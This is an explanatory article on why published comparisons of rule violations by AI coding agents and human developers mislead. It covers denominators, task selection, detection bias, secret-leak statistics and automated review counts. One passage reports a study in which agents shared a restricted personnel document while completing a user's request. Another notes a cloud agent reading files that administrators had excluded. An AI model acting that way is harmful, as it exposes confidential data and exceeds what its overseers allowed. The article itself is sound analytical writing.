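# Comparing rule-violation rates of AI coding agents and human developers

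## What a violation rate is and how a comparison can mislead

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps (reading files, running commands, submitting changes) with little human intervention. Examples include GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Companies and researchers publish figures on how often these agents break rules, many alongside a figure for human developers, and the results conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of agents' contributions to public projects and 4.6% of people's, whereas *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) found more security problems in AI-written Python and Java than in the human versions.

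Both results can be correct, since the two studies counted different things in different work by different AI systems. Interpreting either result requires knowing how code reaches a project, what counts as a violation, what the count is divided by, and who looked for violations.

### How developers and agents submit code

Software teams keep a project's files and their history in a repository, often on the hosting site GitHub. The history is made up of commits, each a saved set of changes. According to GitHub's *Commits*, each commit records what changed, when, and who changed it. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. In code review, other developers read the proposal, ask for corrections, and accept or reject it. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, reviewers can see the discussion, the changed lines, and the results of automated tests and security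 scans.

To compare agents with people, someone must decide who wrote each piece of code. This authorship label rests on a mark or an inference, and it can be wrong. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined pull requests that appeared to come from people. After excluding conventional automation bots, they found traces of a coding agent in the commits of 12.3% of the rest. Company dashboards have their own rules for assigning authorship. Anthropic's counts a merged pull request as written with Claude Code if at least one line matches the agent's output, but does not credit the agent with code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20%. A 500-line change with one AI-written line therefore counts as an AI-assisted pull request when the dashboard counts pull requests, but as only one AI-written line in 500 when it counts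 lines.

A repository contains what an author chose to submit, while a deployment log is a company's record of what an agent does as it works. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export counts of sessions, commits, pull requests, active time and lines added or removed, along with an entry for each completed tool call. By default, the export omits the text of prompts and the details of commands, so an administrator can see that the agent ran a shell command but not which one. The log does not include commands that a developer types into an ordinary terminal.

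### Four kinds of violation

A rule violation is an action or a piece of code that breaks a stated rule. The published figures cover four rather different kinds.

Insecure code breaks a security standard. A typical example is a database query that a program builds by pasting in whatever a user typed, which lets an attacker insert commands. Researchers mostly search for such code automatically, and they find security smells, which are patterns often associated with a vulnerability but not confirmed to be exploitable. Kraishan searched the lines that each pull request added for text patterns associated with eight classes of weakness, and calls the matches smells because they are unconfirmed.

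Leaked credentials are passwords, access keys or tokens that an author has left where others can read them. Deleting one in a later commit does not remove it from the project's history. This kind overlaps with the previous one, so the same event can appear under different headings in different reports. Kraishan, for example, counts hard-coded credentials among the eight classes.

Project policies govern how people may contribute. A project may require a sign-off on every commit, or a disclosure when AI helped write the code. Good code can still break such a policy. Some of these rules apply only when AI is used. A developer who uses no AI cannot break a disclosure rule, so that rule has no human baseline, which is the rate at which people break the same rule on comparable work when violations are detected the same way.

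An agent can take unauthorised actions during its work that leave no trace in the code, such as reading a file that is off limits, deleting data or sending a document to the wrong person. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files in it, including a headcount-planning document that the personnel department had put there temporarily and that only that department and management may see. In tests built from such cases, five models each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong chose these cases because the facts that determined whether an action was allowed were hidden from the model, so the result does not estimate how often such violations happen in ordinary work.

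Companies may also disagree about who or what caused a violation. Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* says that the cloud agent does not apply these exclusions and can read and change the files. One company might record this as the agent exceeding its access, and another as a fault in the product's settings.

### The choice of denominator

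A violation rate is the number of violations divided by a stated amount of work, so it depends on what counts as a violation and how work is measured. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports 484,366 issues in about 302,600 AI-authored commits, or 1.6 per commit. Of these issues, 89.3% are code smells, patterns that mostly make code harder to maintain. Correctness and security errors together come to about 0.17 per commit. Neither rate comes with a human baseline, so we can't use them to judge whether people would have done better.

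The denominator can do more than change the size of a gap: it can change which group looks worse. Suppose that in one month agents complete 300 tasks in 400 commits, with 12 violations, and human developers complete 200 tasks in 500 commits, with 10. Let each agent commit add 52 lines and each human commit 28. (These are the median sizes in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), from a small sample of 41 commits by the agent OpenHands and 58 by people in the same projects. The other numbers are invented.)

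| Violations per | Agents | Humans | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 12 | 10 | Agents |
| Task | 4.0% | 5.0% | Humans |
| Commit | 3.0% | 2.0% | Agents |
| 1,000 added lines | 0.58 | 0.71 | Humans |

The violations are the same in every row. A manager deciding who gets a job will care about the rate per task, while a team that cleans up after incidents will care about the count per month. The rate per commit partly reflects how often an author saves work. The rate per line makes whoever writes more code for the same result look better, and that isn't always the agent. Improta and colleagues had older AI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, write functions from the descriptions of existing human ones. The AI's Python versions averaged 6.6 lines, compared with 12.8 for the human versions. If each version had one flaw, the AI code would have nearly twice the human rate per line but the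 same rate per function.

Real comparisons have this problem too. Kraishan's 2.9% and 4.6% are shares of pull requests with at least one security smell. When smells were counted per added line, the difference between each agent and the human group was negligible in size. Pull requests are also a poor unit when their sizes differ greatly. In the infrastructure projects that Barrak and colleagues studied, the median human pull request changed 71 lines, while the median pull request from an agent working under a developer's account changed 302.

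### Three questions that one rate cannot answer

People bring at least three questions to a comparison of agents and developers:

1. Would the other kind of author have done better on this task?
2. Which group has the lower violation rate on the work it now does?
3. Does adopting agents raise the total number of violations?

Complete counts are enough to compare the violation rates of agents and human developers on their current work. That comparison can help a security team decide where to send its reviewers next month. It is much harder to tell whether a person would have done better on a task that an agent did, because nobody saw the person do it. To estimate this, a researcher can give the same task to both, assign tasks at random, or compare similar tasks and assume they are similar enough. The total number of violations also depends on how much work gets done, so a company's total can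 rise while its rate falls.

Most misleading comparisons take a figure for current work and use it to answer the question about the same task.

### Task selection

Agents and human developers do not get the same work. GitHub suggests starting Copilot on simpler tasks, such as fixing bugs, improving tests and updating documentation. It says developers may prefer to keep some work for themselves, including production-critical issues and tasks involving security, personal data or authentication. A company that follows this advice gives its developers the riskier work, so the two groups' violation rates come from tasks with different levels of risk. Assigning different kinds of work to agents and humans is called task selection, and it changes their violation rates regardless of their care or skill.

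Here is an invented company in which each group does 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Agents: violations | Humans: violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 2 of 300 (0.7%) |
| High-risk | 10 of 100 (10.0%) | 56 of 700 (8.0%) |
| All | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |

Agents break rules more often than humans on both low-risk and high-risk tasks, yet their overall violation rate is a third of the human rate. This happens because 90% of the agents' tasks are low-risk, where violations are rare, while 70% of the humans' tasks are high-risk. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

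The usual repair is to re-weight. One keeps each group's rate for each kind of task, and asks what its overall rate would be if both groups had the same mix:

re-weighted rate = (share of low-risk tasks × low-risk rate) + (share of high-risk tasks × high-risk rate)

With an equal mix, the agents' rate is 0.5 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 10.0% = 5.5%, and the humans' rate is 0.5 × 0.7% + 0.5 × 8.0% = 4.35%. The gap is smaller on the agents' own mix, where the rates are 1.9% and 1.4%, and larger on the humans' mix, where they are 7.3% and 5.8%. Humans have the lower rate each time because they have it on both kinds of task. If agents had been better at one kind and worse at the other, the ranking could have depended on the mix, and anyone publishing a single re-weighted rate would need to explain the weights.

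Re-weighting does not make up for a lack of data. The agents did only 100 high-risk tasks, and ten violations in 100 are compatible with a long-run rate from about 5.5% to 17.4% (a 95% confidence interval). The human rate of 8% lies well inside that range. A real company with these counts could conclude that the raw comparison was misleading, but not yet that its agents were worse. It would need data from more high-risk tasks, which would take longer to collect the more strictly it kept agents away from risky work.

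Such reversals occur in practice. Barrak and colleagues studied whether maintainers, the people who run a project, merged each pull request. This measures acceptance rather than rule-breaking, but the statistics work the same way. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests in which an agent had worked under a developer's account, and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, however, they merged agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones. Developers had been using agents in projects that accept a larger share of pull requests in general, where maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

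The same study shows how strongly the kind of task can affect a violation rate. It counted mild violations called "sustainability smells", which are settings that may waste cloud resources or make them hard to manage. Among paired pull requests that created new infrastructure, about 39% of the agents' and 40% of the humans' introduced such a smell. Among those that only modified existing settings, the figures were 0.9% and 2.7%. Agents that openly identified themselves created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their requests, compared with 21.4% for people. This difference in tasks would make agents look worse, so it is unsafe to assume that task selection always favours them.

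A comparison can still mislead after the data have been sorted once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents to see whether those with a co-author label, which they took as a sign of human involvement, fared better. Across all five agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of the labelled requests and 79.8% of the others. But when the requests were sorted by agent, the labelled ones did better for four of the five. Devin's labelled requests led by 33.5 percentage points, but within the same repositories that lead shrank to 1.6 points, which chance could easily produce. "High-risk" in the invented company is also a coarse label. If managers gave agents the easier half of the high-risk tasks, the re-weighted comparison would still be unfair, and the table would not show it. Matching, which compares agent work only with human work that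 resembles it on recorded features, has the same limit.

### More work, more violations

The total number of violations needs separate treatment because it can rise while the rate falls. Suppose that before the invented company had agents, its developers did their 1,000 tasks, with 58 violations. When the company adds the agents' 1,000 tasks, the rate across all work falls from 5.8% to 3.9%, but the number of violations rises from 58 to 77.

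How many of the 19 additional violations are due to the agents depends on whether people would have done the same tasks without them. If people would have done them at their usual violation rates, they would have caused 14 violations, so the agents added five. If nobody would have done them, the agents added all 19, but the company also got 1,000 more finished tasks. The second case is realistic, since GitHub recommends the cloud agent for work that a team might never have started for lack of resources. In the infrastructure projects that Barrak and colleagues studied, pull requests with identified agent involvement rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, while human ones grew moderately. That looks more like extra work than replacement, although the counts alone cannot prove it.

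### Detection

All of this has assumed that every violation enters the count. In practice a reviewer, a scanner or a monitoring system has to find it first. The chance that this happens, once someone has broken the rule, is the detection probability. Leaving false alarms aside,

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability

Suppose agents and humans both break a rule in 4% of tasks. If a company finds 90% of the agents' violations and 45% of the humans', it will record rates of 3.6% for agents and 1.8% for humans. Agents appear to break the rule twice as often, but the entire gap comes from differential detection, which means that one group's violations are more likely to be found than the other's. If these detection rates stayed the same, agents would have to halve their true rate for the recorded rates to match.

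False alarms raise the recorded rate. If the monitoring also flags 2% of the tasks without a violation, the agents' recorded rate becomes 4% × 90% + 96% × 2%, or about 5.5%, and roughly a third of the flags are mistaken. That share grows as real violations become rarer.

Rule violations by agents and by human developers are probably not equally likely to be detected. GitHub advertises that every step of its cloud agent's work is visible in logs. But when a developer works locally with an AI assistant, their decisions are lost unless they end up in a commit. An agent that opens a forbidden file may therefore leave a record when a person doing the same would not. The amount of human review also varies between agents. Kraishan found that Copilot pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those from Codex and Devin typically received one or two quick reviews. The review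 records covered only agents, so they don't show whether people's code received the same scrutiny.

The bias can also run the other way. Improta and colleagues point out that today's review habits and checking tools were developed around human code and may miss the mistakes typical of AI. Even a complete log may not make a violation apparent. In the onboarding folder example, the log would show that an assistant successfully shared three files at a user's request, and only someone who knew about the restriction on the third file would recognise a violation.

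If the detection probabilities are known, dividing each observed rate by its detection probability gives the true rate, which is 4% in both cases (3.6% ÷ 0.90 and 1.8% ÷ 0.45). But these probabilities can't be calculated from the logs, which don't include the violations that monitoring missed. To estimate them, a company would have to draw random samples of agent and human work, including tasks that raised no alarm, and have the same reviewers examine both without knowing whether an agent or a human did each task.

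## Leaked passwords and keys in commits labelled as AI-written

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, scans public GitHub commits for secrets, which are credentials such as passwords, private keys and API keys (strings that let one program use another's service). According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 3.2% of commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

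GitGuardian warns on its blog against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since developers decide what to accept, edit and publish. It adds in its press release that less experienced programmers may lack security awareness and ignore an AI tool's warnings. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) omits this caution and presents the result as a doubling "compared to human developers".

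### One scanner for both groups

GitGuardian's scanner looks for two kinds of secret. Specific secrets belong to a known service, and the scanner can identify them by a prefix, a pattern or a checksum. Generic secrets, such as ordinary passwords, have no fixed format, so a machine-learning model predicts from the context whether a string is one. Another model then discards probable false alarms. In the company's internal tests, about 99% of flagged strings were secrets.

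The same scanner checks labelled and unlabelled commits, so neither group is examined more closely than the other. With 1.94 billion commits in the year, chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls the totals in an earlier edition "a vendor measurement, not a census", because they depend on which secrets the detectors cover and how the company handles duplicates. That objection matters more for the total number of leaks than for the comparison, since the same choices apply to both groups.

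Those choices may still favour one group. GitHub's Push Protection blocks many common credentials before they become public, and GitGuardian reports that keys for newer AI services are more likely to get past it. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. If people who code with Claude Code use more of these services, the same carelessness will produce more recorded leaks in their commits.

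It is also unclear whether the two percentages count commits or secrets. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits containing a credential, but it looks like the number of secrets per 100 commits. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits, or 1.48 per 100 commits, and since one commit can contain several secrets, the share of commits with at least one should be lower. The 3.2% is probably also a count of secrets, because commits listing Claude Code made up 0.4% of the total and accounted for 0.9% of leaks, or about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits. If a Claude Code commit with a leak tends to contain more secrets than a human commit with a leak, the gap in the share of commits with a leak is less than twofold.

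### The gap closed during 2025

The annual average doesn't show how much the leak rate changed during the year. Commits listing Claude Code rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. By the company's own figures, their leak rate climbed to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human baseline, then fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, roughly level with the baseline.

GitGuardian links the fall to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. But the rate had already started to fall by then, and the tool's user base was growing very fast, so a change in the mix of users could have had the same effect.

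The monthly and annual figures are inconsistent. December alone accounts for more than a quarter of the year's roughly 7.8 million labelled commits (0.4% of 1.94 billion). Even if every other month had matched August's rate, the annual rate would have been about 26 per 1,000, or 2.6%. The published annual rate of 3.2% is higher than the rate in the worst month, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. The rise and fall are probably real, but "twice as often" is a rough figure.

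### AI commits in the baseline

GitGuardian calls its comparison group all public commits in some places and human-only commits in others. If it means all commits, Claude Code's work is on both sides of the comparison, which makes the gap look too small. Suppose such AI commits made up 5% of the total. The rate for the rest would be

(1.5% − 0.05 × 3.2%) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.4%

An AI share of 5% is a high estimate for 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* puts the share at 1.6% of non-bot commits in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026, counting only projects with at least one AI-attributed commit. Using the 0.4% share that GitGuardian measured for Claude Code, the leak rate for the remaining commits is 1.49%, so the overlap makes little difference.

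### Longer commits

Commit length matters much more. From April 2025, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as the others. If every line carries the same small risk of containing a secret, a commit that is twice as long will leak about twice as often. Twice 1.5% is 3.0%, close to the 3.2% that GitGuardian reports, so length alone would produce almost the whole gap. The timing fits as well: GitGuardian says that the lengths had evened out by the end of the year, when the leak rates also met. (Elsewhere it says that Claude Code commits remain consistently larger.)

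Constant risk per line is a rough assumption. Keys tend to sit in the few lines that connect a program to a service, so an extra hundred lines of tests may add no risk. GitGuardian's commit lengths are also means, which a few enormous commits can distort. In the small OpenHands sample in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the medians differ by a factor of 1.9 but the means by a factor of 8.1, largely because of outliers such as one commit that added 143,802 lines. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared medians in 1,226 established projects between June 2025 and August 2026, and found 60 changed lines for Claude Code and 21 for people. Claude Code's commits are longer by either measure, but how much of the gap in leak rates their length explains depends on which measure is used. Comparing leaks per 1,000 lines in each group would be a more direct test. GitGuardian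 has the data for it, but charts commit length and leak rate separately.

Even that figure would be open to interpretation. Commits may be longer only because developers commit less often when they use an agent, which would make the rate per commit misleading. The agent may also write more code for the same feature, in which case the rate per line would be misleading. Counting leaks per finished task would avoid both problems.

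### Newer programmers and projects with more keys

People who use Claude Code may differ in experience from those who don't. According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. Beginners may be more likely to rely on an agent and to paste a password into their code. If so, their commits would leak more passwords whichever tool they used.

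An invented example shows how large this difference would have to be. Suppose beginners leak passwords or keys in 4% of commits and experienced developers in 1%, with or without AI. Beginners would then have to write about 17% of all commits to produce the overall rate of 1.5%, and about 73% of commits made with Claude Code to produce its rate of 3.2%. A user base that skewed towards beginners seems unlikely, so inexperience probably explains only part of the gap. GitGuardian doesn't give leak rates by experience, so its data can't confirm this.

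Commits labelled as AI-written may also come from projects with more keys to leak. A program that calls a language model, a search service and a hosted database needs a key for each. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, up 81% on the year before. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Popular set-up guides for the protocol have users put their keys directly into these files, so a person following one by hand can leak a key just as an agent can.

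Some leaks come from the tool itself. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in Claude Code settings files that users had published. Claude Code writes to these files when a user tells it not to ask again for permission. Apiiro found another 1,160 in project histories, shared settings and saved chat transcripts. Developers who don't use the agent can't leak keys this way. These numbers are tiny compared with GitGuardian's totals, but they are evidence that users and projects don't explain the entire gap.

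Comparing commits within the same project would remove some of these differences. The gap is also reversed in pooled data on pull requests, where hard-coded credentials are more common in people's work than in agents'.

### How a commit gets its authorship label

GitGuardian counts a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's own account authored or pushed it, or if its message contains a co-author line, an entry beginning "Co-Authored-By" that gives the tool's address. For the Claude Code comparison it used co-author lines, which was sensible because most Claude Code work is committed under the developer's name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods, and searching for the bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them.

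Co-author lines are optional, though. Horikawa and colleagues point out that Claude Code lets users replace the line with any text, and that Cursor lets them turn it off. Lines can also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, combining its commits into one before merging. Whether they survive depends on how the new commit message is put together, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). The census found only 843 commits with Codex's mark, although one dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests.

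Researchers who study pull requests can also check the name of the branch, the separate copy of the project in which someone prepared the change. Some cloud-based agents start branch names with a fixed prefix such as "codex/" or "copilot/". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses branch names, co-author lines and bot accounts, and treats the last two as a lower bound on AI use. A human-sounding branch name is weak evidence that no agent was involved, because a developer may have continued an agent's work on their own machine.

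An older approach relies on developers to state in the code that they used AI. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and analysed 7,703 files. A security scanner found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the files. They had no human comparison group and could only find code whose author had chosen to acknowledge the help.

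Commits can also be labelled as written with an AI tool that their authors did not use. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding Copilot as co-author to commits whose authors had not used it, and TechRadar reports that Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. This came too late to affect GitGuardian's 2025 data, but anyone who repeats the analysis for Copilot in 2026 will have to account for the mislabelled commits.

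### Unlabelled AI code in the human group

All these gaps lead researchers to count some AI work as human. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in a widely used dataset, and Barrak and colleagues' figure for infrastructure projects was 12.3%. Neither figure includes AI work that left no sign.

Suppose that AI commits leak at 3% and truly human ones at 1%, a gap of two percentage points, and that 20% of the "human" group is unlabelled AI work. If the hidden AI commits leak at the same rate as the labelled ones, the human group's recorded rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, and the recorded gap shrinks to 1.6 points. In general,

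recorded gap = (1 − hidden AI share of the human group) × true gap

This is why *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which compares agents' code with people's after merging, warns that undisclosed AI help in the people's code may lead it to understate the differences.

The formula fails if people who leave the label on differ from people who remove it. The true human leak rate is 1% in every row here, and the rate for labelled AI commits is 3%.

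| Leak rate of hidden AI commits | Recorded human rate | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (careful users hide the label) | 0.9% | 2.1 points |
| 3% (same as labelled commits) | 1.4% | 1.6 points |
| 6% (careless users hide the label) | 2.0% | 1.0 point |

In the first row, the labelled commits also make AI work as a whole look worse than it is, because they leave out the careful users. Hidden AI work has therefore probably made GitGuardian's gap too small, unless the people who remove Claude Code's label are unusually careful. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* avoids the problem by having no human baseline, on the grounds that a reliable one is hard to build.

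### Guessing authorship from the code

A statistical classifier can label commits that carry no mark by learning how AI and human code tend to differ. To test how well this works, Horikawa and colleagues removed the agents' marks from commits and trained several classifiers to identify which commits had carried them. In their main test, 5.9% of the commits were by agents, and the best classifier had a precision of 33.2%, meaning that about two-thirds of the commits it flagged as AI-written had a human label. Some of these may have been unmarked AI work, which the test could not detect. Precision was this low partly because AI commits are rare.

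Long commit messages and large changes provided most of the useful evidence that a commit was AI-written. Horikawa and colleagues also paired Claude Code commits with human ones of similar size from the same project, language and month. Their main classifier rated the Claude Code commit as more likely to be AI-written in 54% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A study that used a classifier like this would put long commits into its AI group, and would find more flaws per commit there simply because the commits were longer.

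*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a classifier to identify AI-written code. The study covers file changes from GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects between January 2022 and mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The classifier combines five existing detectors, originally built for AI-written prose. If the most cautious detector labels a file AI-written with over 90% confidence, the classifier uses that label. Otherwise it uses a weighted average of all five.

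Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on about 40,000 human files from 2008 to 2010 and as many files written by 11 language models, keeping 70% of all the files for the final test. Precision was 71.6%, and the classifier caught 72.2% of the AI files, which implies that it also labelled about 29% of the human files as AI. At that error rate, a collection containing no AI code would appear to be 29% AI-written. The reported AI shares range from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so the Java figure is lower than false alarms alone should produce. The classifier must therefore make errors at a different rate on modern code than it did in the test, and the study did not measure that rate. The study also puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, though most of that year came before the release of ChatGPT.

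The study's main comparison of AI and people is that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities and AI less than a quarter. These are shares, not rates, which also depend on how much code each wrote. If AI introduced 20% of the vulnerabilities, for example, its rate would be 2.25 times the human rate if it wrote 10% of the code, but less than two-fifths of the human rate if it wrote 40%. GitGuardian gives both shares for Claude Code, 0.9% of leaks and 0.4% of commits, so readers can calculate a relative rate. Wang and colleagues' file shares come from the 1,000 popular projects, while their vulnerabilities come from a separate collection, so dividing one by the other would not give a rate for either. Vulnerabilities also enter the public catalogue only after someone has found and reported them, so those in recent code have had less time to appear there.

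The classifier's errors are a more basic problem. At the error rate seen in the test, it would label about 29% of vulnerabilities as AI-written even if people had written all of them, which is more than the share the study attributes to AI.

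## Flaws counted by an automated code reviewer

GitGuardian's scanner looks only for credentials, and it is usually clear whether a string is one. An automated code reviewer makes much looser judgements. It reads a pull request, usually with the help of a language model, and comments on whatever looks wrong, risky or untidy. CodeRabbit, which sells such a reviewer, has published a widely quoted comparison based on issues of this kind. *Our new report* (2025) gives an average of 10.83 issues per pull request for AI-assisted work and 6.45 for human work, a ratio of about 1.7.

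### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

The sample consists of 470 pull requests to open-source projects on GitHub. CodeRabbit found signs of AI co-authorship in 320 of them and assumed that people had written the other 150. It says it can't guarantee this, and any undetected AI work among the 150 would probably make the gap between the two groups look too small. The company doesn't explain in its summary or press release how it chose the pull requests, or whether both groups came from the same projects.

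Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports the number of critical and major issues per 100 pull requests. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of minor and trivial issues.

| Severity | AI-assisted | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 341 | 240 | 1.4 |
| Major | 447 | 257 | 1.7 |
| Minor and trivial | 295 | 148 | 2.0 |

The gap between AI and human pull requests is widest for the least serious issues, although CodeRabbit says that severity "escalates with AI". Critical issues make up 31% of the AI total and 37% of the human total. The table also implies that the average human pull request contains 2.4 critical issues. That seems implausibly high for ordinary open-source contributions, so "critical" probably means something milder here than in an incident report.

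CodeRabbit's summary reports that security issues were "up to 2.74×" higher, its press release gives 1.5 to 2 times, and Help Net Security puts the overall ratio at about 1.5. The largest figure presumably applies to a single type of weakness, so the gap for security as a whole is slightly smaller than for issues in general.

According to CodeRabbit's press release, the company compared the groups using Poisson rate ratios, which in their basic form assume that issues occur independently at a steady rate. Under that assumption, an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request would put fewer than one in ten of them above 15 issues, but the 90th percentile was 26. Issues cluster in certain pull requests, and unless CodeRabbit corrected for this, its confidence intervals are too narrow. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if each group's standard deviation were as large as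 its average, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2.8 to 6.0 issues.

The size of the pull requests is a bigger problem. CodeRabbit "normalized" its counts to issues per 100 pull requests, which only multiplies the average per pull request by 100. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions an adjustment for length. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer on average, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line.

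### Comments that are not violations

An automated reviewer also comments on code that breaks no rule, though the press release calls the issues "defects". *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the headings CodeRabbit's tool puts on its comments include "Nitpick" and "Refactor suggestion" as well as "Potential issue". CodeRabbit's comparison includes readability, naming and formatting as well as security and logic.

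Developers often disagree with the tool. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to, from 239 projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to further discussion. In about 24% of all the comments, the reported problem did not exist. For example, the tool marked an endless loop as critical, but the developer replied that the server already prevented it. A further 24% made valid suggestions that went against a deliberate design choice or the developer's own preference.

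These percentages come from the 9% of comments that got a reply. A developer who agrees with a comment may simply fix the code, so the tool's record across all its comments could be better. Developers can also be wrong about their own code. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by asking experts to judge a sample of comments without seeing the developers' responses. The experts found a real issue behind 60.7% of 150 comments from 11 tools, and behind 17 of the 32 from CodeRabbit. Two of the paper's authors work for CodeRabbit's competitors. Because only 32 comments were from CodeRabbit, its true share could be between about 36% and 69%.

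### How one tool can inflate one group's count

False alarms distort the ratio between the two groups only if they make up a larger share of one group's comments than of the other's. If half the comments in each group were mistaken, removing them would leave the ratio at 1.7. Length can make the shares differ.

Suppose every pull request, AI or human, contains five real flaws that the tool finds, and the tool adds one false alarm for every 50 lines. At Barrak and colleagues' median lengths of 71 lines for people and 302 for agents, the tool would report 6.4 issues in the human pull request and 11.0 in the agent's. These figures are very close to CodeRabbit's published averages, although the number of real flaws is the same in both. With CodeRabbit's mix of 320 AI and 150 human pull requests, just under half of all comments would be false alarms, which fits the experts' verdict. In practice,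 longer changes probably contain more real flaws too, so this is an extreme case, but the published averages don't rule it out.

Dividing the number of flaws by lines of code would only partly solve the problem, because reviewers also miss a larger share of flaws in long changes. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the problems that developers later fixed had already been raised by an automated reviewer. For every tool, that share was far lower in pull requests of 1,000 or more lines than in those of up to 50. A count per line would therefore understate the flaw rate of whichever group writes the longest changes. Comparing agents and people within narrow size bands is safer.

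Coding style can also inflate a count. CodeRabbit found over three times as many readability issues in the AI group, and 2.66 times as many formatting problems. It explains that AI code often departs from a project's own conventions. These departures may be real, if minor, violations where the project has written its conventions down, but otherwise they are differences in taste. Logic and correctness issues were also 75% more common in the AI group, so style can't account for the whole difference.

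Whether a review comment identifies a real flaw can depend on what the code is for. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit flagged missing error handling, and the developer replied that it was left out on purpose because the code was a prototype. CodeRabbit reports nearly twice as many gaps in error handling in AI-assisted work. If people use AI more for prototypes, some of those gaps will be deliberate.

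A reviewer built on a language model may judge AI and human code differently. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) cites evidence that such models can favour text resembling their own output, which would make AI code look better than it is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes experiments in which the stated author of a text changed the score a model gave it. CodeRabbit does not say in its summary whether its tool could see the signs of AI authorship that the company used to sort the pull requests.

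CodeRabbit's figures are reasonable evidence that a team using its tool will get more comments on AI-assisted pull requests, but weak evidence that AI-assisted code breaks rules 1.7 times as often.

### More scrutiny, or less

CodeRabbit at least counted issues in both groups with the same tooling. In ordinary development, how closely a team checks a change can depend on who wrote it. In the CodeRabbit blog post *Why 2025 was the year the internet kept breaking*, Putrevu (2025) recommends automatically sending AI-generated pull requests through stricter review, with extra scans and more human oversight.

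Reviewing AI-written code more strictly than human code may be a sensible precaution, but it distorts any later comparison of their flaw rates. Suppose an ordinary review finds half the flaws in a change. A second, independent review of the same quality would raise the share to 75%. If only AI work gets the second review, its recorded flaw rate will be one and a half times the human rate even when the code is equally good. The stricter review also leaves fewer flaws to cause incidents after release, so agents could look worse than people in a company's review records but better in its incident records.

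The results on GitHub are more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

| Pull requests reviewed by | Agents' work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| At least one AI reviewer | 65.3% | 49.0% |

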